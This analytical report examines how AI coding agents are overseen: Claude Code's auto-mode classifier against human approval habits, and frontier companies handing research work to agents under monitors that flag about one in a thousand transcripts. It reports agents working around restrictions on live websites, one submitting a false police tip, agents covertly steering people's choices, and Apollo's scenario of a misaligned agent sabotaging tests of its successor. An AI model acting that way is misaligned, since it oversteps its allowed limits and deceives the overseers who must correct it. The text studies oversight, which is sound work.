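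If an administrator had already set a starting mode for her organization, that setting stayed in place. When auto mode was still a research preview, an administrator on a Team or Enterprise plan had to enable it before users could turn it on, according to an unofficial copy of *Permission modes* from that time. The current version of Anthropic's *Permission modes* says auto mode is available unless an administrator disables it, so an administrator who does nothing now allows auto mode, whereas before she would have blocked it. Organizations with special settings for US health privacy law still start in manual mode.

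Customers kept the formal authority to choose who checks the agent, and a developer can return to manual mode with a keystroke. But the vendor made that choice for organizations that had never discussed it. US cities have a similar problem when vendors add AI features to software already under contract, although the coding agent's customers had already chosen to use AI, and the vendor changed who checks it.

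Anthropic later extended auto mode beyond programming. On October 22 it announced that most Claude apps would start new sessions in auto mode from the following week, and noted that its published data covered only Claude Code. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their organizations' default. A September 29 release had made some unattended runs start in auto mode, but a later version returned them to manual mode, where the agent can't take an action that needs approval unless someone has arranged for it beforehand.

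### The case for letting a classifier approve

Anthropic reported that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts, and inferred that many users were clicking without reading. But a 3 percent rejection rate, like a low override rate, doesn't prove poor review, because most prompts may have concerned harmless commands.

Users were much more critical of plans than of smaller requests. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts a task, and users rejected 39 percent of these plans. This shows that they are willing to refuse, but a user who rejects a plan because she prefers a different design might still not notice a dangerous command. The contrast is some evidence that people use their judgment when asked one substantial question about what the agent should do, and weaker evidence that they neglect small questions.

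The data on standing permissions are harder to interpret as evidence of careful review. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had created at least one rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reported that 5 percent allowed any command outright and another 43 percent had rules nearly as broad in practice, but it did not make clear whether these were percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. In the first case, nearly everyone with a rule had given the agent almost unlimited permission. In the second, about half of them had, or about a quarter of all active users.

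A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. For these users, auto mode adds a check, because the classifier reviews actions that would otherwise have gone ahead. Auto mode also suspends the broadest standing permissions while it is on. Many users had therefore already moved away from manual approval, by saving approvals one at a time, before Anthropic changed the default.

The most direct evidence came from an experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Anthropic then had the classifier judge the same commands. Its published totals imply this breakdown:

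| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, while the classifier stopped 89 percent. Keeping both checks would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone. The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell during a session, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Most experiments on deference to algorithms were too short to detect such a decline.

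Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. These sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions.

This comparison is limited because it covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, then at Anthropic's rates about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would have caused serious harm, making auto mode slightly worse overall. The actual flag counts may well favor auto mode, but Anthropic did not publish them. Users also chose their own mode at that time, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

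Two outside companies tested auto mode against attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, supplied synthetic attacks, and the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Trajectory Labs tested whether hostile instructions planted in material the agent reads could take control of it. None of its 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But Anthropic's latest models also resisted all but 0.09 percent of attacks on average in bypass mode, which runs without the classifier.

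### A comparison with habitual clicking

Anthropic had an interest in the result because it sells models for long tasks, which are more useful if nobody has to approve their actions by hand. It reported that auto mode users on its business plans completed about 25 percent more code changes. Anthropic also wrote the classifier's rules and did not explain how it had chosen the dangerous commands. If those commands closely resembled the ones the rules describe, the 89 percent figure would overstate how well the classifier handles less obvious dangers.

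The testers were working in a test environment, and developers might read permission prompts more carefully when a mistake could erase their own company's records. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more alert, but they didn't know that the study concerned permission prompts. The setting is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the testers and the classifier, because the testers could have stopped five times as many dangerous commands and still have stopped fewer than the classifier did.

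However, the study mostly measured habitual clicking, and some people review carefully. Anthropic acknowledged in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. It had tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In one kind of case, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of the code), and the agent starts deleting shared copies when the user may have meant only her own. The classifier missed about nine of the 52 cases (17 percent). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something in the session for the user's consent.

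The classifier had blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, so it wasn't catching dangerous actions simply by refusing many harmless ones. It has changed since March, and the August commands were different, so the two miss rates don't show whether it improved.

Suppose that careful reviewers stop 95 percent of dangerous commands (a hypothetical figure), habitual clickers stop 13.6 percent, and the classifier stops 89 percent. Moving everyone to the classifier would then stop more dangerous commands overall unless more than about 93 percent of users were careful. But for careful reviewers, the move would raise the share of dangerous commands that get through from 5 to 11 percent. A small team that runs a bank's payment system might consist mostly of such reviewers. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

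The exemption for people who had set their own starting mode did little to help these reviewers, because manual approval was the old default and anyone content with it had no reason to set it. According to its documentation, Claude Code shows these users a notice the first time it starts one of their sessions in auto mode, and they have to act on it to return to manual approval.

There is therefore good evidence that the classifier is safer than what most users were doing, but weaker evidence for changing the default without asking each organization. A stronger test would have assigned the default at random to real accounts and counted serious harm in all their sessions. It could also have included another option, such as prompting only for the most dangerous actions, to find out whether people read prompts more carefully when they see fewer.

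### What developers report about their own approvals

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 percent of the 107 said they read permission requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them, and 21 percent approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee described reading nothing when they had three hours to deliver a piece of work.

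Seventy-seven percent of respondents also said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. Yet testers approved 86 percent of clearly dangerous commands. Developers may overestimate how careful they are, or the testers may have been less careful because nothing of theirs was at risk. Salerno and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right because they had only self-reports.

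A user's repeated approval of an agent's requests may not reflect a preference. Some researchers have proposed permission systems that learn from a user's past answers when to stop asking. If a developer approves 50 requests because she is tired or running late, such a system could treat those approvals as permission to approve the next 50 itself.

Writing rules in advance may not solve the problem either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants who wrote their own policies blocked less overreach than those who approved each action or relied on an automated reviewer. They had set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was working, and then approved most of the overreach themselves.

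An agent can also do more than it was asked without breaking a permission rule. One interviewee gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. The permission limited where the agent could act, not what it could do there, so an administrator who checked only whether it had stayed inside the workspace would have found nothing wrong.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that those who reviewed code carefully were not significantly less likely to approve agents' actions without close review. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of those, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. Code review can't fully substitute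 for reviewing actions, because an action such as deleting data or reading a password may leave no trace in the code.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of other developers. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, and quick approval can be reasonable for a familiar, low-risk action.

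On the more favorable reading of Anthropic's February figures, developers who grant agents more autonomy are replacing approval with other protections. If so, they should report more safeguards, such as restricted access or extra review of high-risk changes. Wu and colleagues found no such link in their survey, and developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. However, 57 percent of all respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. The researchers did not test whether these were the same people who approved actions quickly, so the more favorable reading remains possible.

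How much autonomy an agent received depended more on the developer than on the work. Differences between developers accounted for about 28 percent of the variation in reported autonomy, while differences between activities such as testing, planning and security work accounted for only about 2 percent. An organization that leaves permissions to its staff may therefore have a different delegation policy for each developer. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on which actions need approval and review the agents' actions as well as their code. Only 20 percent of the developers reported logging or auditing those actions. Without such a record, an organization can't compare what its agents did with what people had approved.

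## AI companies handing research decisions to their own agents

The companies that sell coding agents also use them to develop their next AI models. The agents write research code, prepare training data, run experiments and analyze the results. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2026) separates three things a company can hand over to its agents: doing this work, reviewing it, and deciding what to research or release.

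*Apollo Update May 2026* uses "handoff" to mean people giving AI systems significant decision-making power. A newer, broader definition also covers delegated work such as writing code. A company whose agents write nearly all its code has handed off a great deal under the newer definition, but may have handed off nothing under the older one.

### How much of the work agents do

Anthropic reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company rated AI involvement from 0 (none) to 5 (full autonomy). Claude "leads" a task, at level 4, if it completes most of it from a high-level request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the output. At level 3, it does large parts of the task under close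 human direction. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above. Claude was not fully autonomous in any kind of work that Anthropic measured (also reported by Wallstreetcn, 2026).

By this definition, Claude leads when a researcher asks it to find out why a training run slowed down and then accepts or rejects its fix. The 26 percent figure therefore measures who does the work, and people still decide whether to accept it. In its summary, Apollo nevertheless infers from this figure that agents are increasingly making important decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. Later in the report, Pistillo and colleagues describe decision-making as the least advanced part of handoff and say that humans control these decisions. The companies' own documents better support this later account.

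The overall share of tasks that agents lead also doesn't show where they work alone. Suppose a company has ten research projects with ten tasks each, and agents lead 26 of the 100 tasks. They might lead two or three tasks in every project, with people closely involved in the rest, or they might lead every task in two projects and six in a third. Apollo therefore wants companies to identify any line of research in which agents lead every task.

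In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, OpenAI gives its latest estimates of how often agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46 percent without human intervention in October, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates also varied by the kind of work. They were 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

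These figures are success rates, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's 26 percent, which is a share of all the work. They may have risen partly because researchers learned which tasks to hand over. In an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If the November estimates come from a similar method, they depend on an AI system's review of other AI systems' work.

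Oversight depends as much on the amount of work agents do as on their success rate. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Pistillo and colleagues report that it used 5.7 by November. At that ratio, a researcher who spent her whole day checking her agents' work would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of it. If she spent a quarter of her day checking, she would have less than three. Agents can therefore gain what Aghion and Tirole call real authority simply by producing more work than researchers can check.

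### How much people review

Other AI systems now do most of the checking. Anthropic's monitors examine transcripts, which are records of what an agent wrote and did in a session, and flag those that might show harmful behavior. Pistillo and colleagues estimated how many of these transcripts people read by combining figures from two Anthropic documents:

| | If monitors flag 2 in 1,000 | If monitors flag 1 in 1,000 |
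|---|---|---|
| Flagged transcripts a week | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Implied total a week | 50 million | 100 million |
| Read by people | about 50 | about 50 |
| Share of all transcripts | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2 million |

The estimate assumes that the flagging rate and the weekly number of flags describe the same monitoring system over similar periods. Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform, and the company did not publish a total to check the result against. The estimate also counts only dedicated safety review. It leaves out researchers who read their own agents' output or reject the agents' code, so it does not mean that people see only one in a million of the things agents do.

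People read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, after AI systems have filtered and summarized the flags. The review can still be good with such a low share if the filter works well. Suppose 20 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts in a week show serious misbehavior. A good filter might put 19 of them among the 50 that people read, while with a filter no better than a random draw, reviewers would expect to see one about every two years. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate the summarizing and human review steps, so outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth.

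OpenAI's reports imply that between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of its internal coding sessions went to a person for review. Neither company has published a test of its human reviewers. Apollo proposes a test in which a company plants flaws in its agents' work and counts how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. US airports already test security screeners in a similar way, by projecting false images of weapons onto their X-ray displays.

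Monitors can also act without waiting for a person. Wallstreetcn reports that Anthropic analyzed more than a billion agent decisions from August, and that its monitoring blocked about one in 47,000 before they took effect. That comes to more than 21,000 decisions. The figure doesn't show how many of the blocked decisions would have done harm, or how many harmful ones went ahead.

Even when a person gets involved, stopping an agent can take longer than noticing a problem. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, monitoring flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company didn't stop the run for another two and a half hours. Apollo wants companies to report this whole delay. It warns that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could read only 50 a week, the backlog would take years to clear. That assumes people would have to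 read every flag at their usual pace. Anthropic already receives far more flags than its staff read, so in practice the danger is probably that the filter selecting flags for review would discard important ones.

### Who approves training runs and releases

OpenAI says that people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company still describes humans as central to AI development. Pistillo and colleagues, citing AI companies' safety policies, report that the most consequential approvals rest with senior staff, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees.

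AI companies have started to hand smaller research decisions to their agents. In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful role was to set the direction. OpenAI found in August that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced. But a decision can take very few words. If an agent wrote 50,000 words of code and then one sentence recommending that the company scale up an experiment, the sentence could matter more than the code.

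The people who approve a release rely on safety tests, monitoring results and internal risk reports. Agents also help produce this evidence by generating test data and environments and by summarizing, filtering and analyzing the findings. An executive who reads the final report depends on other people's choices about what to leave out, as did the Cabinet committee that approved Robodebt. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which people's AI agents were covertly assigned to favor one option, and people chose that option 86 percent of the time. Some would have chosen it anyway, so the figure overstates the agents' influence, but it is a reason to ask how approvers reached their views.

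METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of its models. METR thought the answers provided little evidence about overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and its earlier research had shown that people find it difficult to answer such questions accurately.

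In October, METR reviewed a different part of Anthropic's next risk report, from August. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, an executive who relied on the report may have made a sound decision, but the main reason it was sound will weaken as models become more capable.

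### A safety threshold met on a forecast

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages risks from its models, includes a threshold that is met if the company observes or expects a dramatic acceleration of progress by AI. In a securities filing of November 2, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met it, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

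METR had just published its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to a summary by Globaia, METR would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times, and its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. AI contributed mainly by helping researchers, and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

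A good argument for acting on a forecast is that if new safeguards take six months to build, a company that waits until it observes the acceleration will spend those six months without them. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and two honest managers could disagree by a year about when the company will cross the threshold. It is also unclear how the announcement affects who makes decisions. Anthropic told investors it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more research, but did not specify which decisions.

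### Why the companies hand over more

Speed is the most immediate reason AI companies hand research decisions to their own agents. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems because this speeds up its work. It also reports that Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for a person's input.

Removing waits for human approval speeds up a project more as the rest of the work gets faster, a consequence of what computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose a project needs 90 hours of research and ten hours of human review and approval, and agents can do any of this ten times as fast. Handing over the first ten hours of research saves nine hours out of 100. Once agents do all the research, the project takes 19 hours, ten of which are review and approval. Handing those over too saves another nine hours,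 but this nearly doubles the project's pace because the total falls from 19 hours to ten. The incentive to delegate is therefore strongest for review and approval, when a person might still reject the work. Competition adds to this incentive because companies expect an early lead in automated research to last.

OpenAI argues that automated research could lower the cost of advanced AI so that more people benefit from it. An automated researcher could also work on preventing misalignment and on defenses against dangerous agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes one of Anthropic's scenarios, in which people still set the research direction while 100-person companies do the work of 100,000-person organizations. These are forecasts, and the usage figures show only that agents are doing more work, not that such benefits will follow.

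OpenAI has acknowledged that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors (Fortune, 2026). It has said that whether to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices.

### Apollo's warning

Pistillo and colleagues argue that a company could hand control of its research to a misaligned agent without knowing it. Such an agent could influence how the company trains the next model, or sabotage the tests meant to reveal that model's faults. The next model might then be misaligned too, and more capable. They call this a "misalignment cycle". Human review would weaken at the same time, because people would see a smaller share of the work and understand less of it.

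Even without fully automated research, an agent with harmful aims could affect its successor if it had enough access and reviewers missed what it did. In its October review, METR judged that the models' limited capabilities kept the risk low, but it found the evidence from safeguards weak. The review therefore gives some reassurance about the present but little about the future.

Apollo's timeline seems too confident. Apollo expects handoff to be complete, with no human direction or approval left, between 2027 and 2028, and says the companies expect this too. But OpenAI's target for March 2028 is an automated researcher that works under human supervision, so the company could meet its target on time and still keep people in charge of every major decision.

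Apollo also has a commercial interest in the subject. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was setting up a team to build safety products, starting with monitoring for AI agents. Rules requiring more monitoring could bring it customers. This is a reason to check its interpretations, though most of its figures come from the AI companies.

### Taking powers back

Both companies have withdrawn some of what they delegated. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it. The company judged the overall impact to be minimal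 but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Anthropic suspended one of its agents' powers and let them keep doing the rest of the work. This was probably easier than it would be for a benefits agency that had dismissed its caseworkers, because Anthropic controls the systems its agents run on. But the company may now learn less about how a model behaves on real websites, because its tests no longer use live ones.

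After a hacking incident involving its agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training on July 20, then restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 7, OpenAI required more secure environments for work on its Astra model because early evidence suggested the model might have critical hacking abilities.

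In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59 percent. Increased use by other models offset about 85 percent of the drop, so by this measure, restricting one model did little to slow OpenAI's research overall. That makes such restrictions easier for a company to accept, but less effective at giving its reviewers time to catch up.

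### Decisions reserved for people

Apollo wants companies to disclose which decisions they will keep in human hands however capable their agents become. It suggests that policymakers develop a common list, which could include:

- approving a costly training run or scaling up experiments
- deploying a model, whether inside the company or to the public
- weakening the oversight of AI agents
- using a particular version of a model as the basis for further development
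- delaying or pausing development because of a risk assessment
- shutting down agents or training runs, and retiring or replacing models

The decision to weaken oversight may be the most important one on the list, because it affects how well people can check all the others. It is also easy to overlook. A classification of AI research tasks by the research group Epoch AI includes deciding which experiments to run and whether to commit large amounts of computing power, but not whether to relax the monitoring of agents. A company that used this classification to report what it had delegated could omit that decision without being deceptive.

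Decisions reserved for people also need a clear boundary. If a company requires a person's approval only for experiments that cost more than $1 million, an agent can spend $5 million without approval by running 50 experiments at $100,000 each. Apollo's proposal partly addresses this by having companies report how much computing power agents can allocate at their own discretion. Such a limit restricts an agent's research spending, much as a customer's permission settings restrict the commands a coding agent can run.

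A person's signature doesn't show that she made up her own mind. Apollo proposes that companies give approvers some deliberately flawed proposals from agents and report how many the approvers reject. Apollo notes that such tests probably overstate how well people do, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Executives who approve only a few major training runs a year might easily guess which proposal was the test. The method would work better on more frequent decisions, such as whether to scale up an experiment. Apollo also wants companies to describe any case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people.

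### What outsiders can check

No general rule requires these companies to publish how much they have delegated. They choose what to measure and when to report it, so Anthropic has a figure for the share of work that AI leads, while OpenAI has one for tasks that AI completes unaided. OpenAI has said that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress toward self-improving AI. Apollo wants a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to develop a common standard, with independent checks of what the companies report, similar to model validation at banks.

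METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much a voluntary check can reveal. METR saw internal data and could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, aiming to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that evidence was redacted and whether its findings depended on it, but readers can't judge whether that evidence supports the conclusions.

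According to Pistillo and colleagues, the assessment was also supposed to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but this check was dropped partway through. Outsiders have the company's own figure, about 6 percent of the computing power for AI research in one week of July. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to what its internal risk assessment teams have, so they can monitor measures like these and report incidents.
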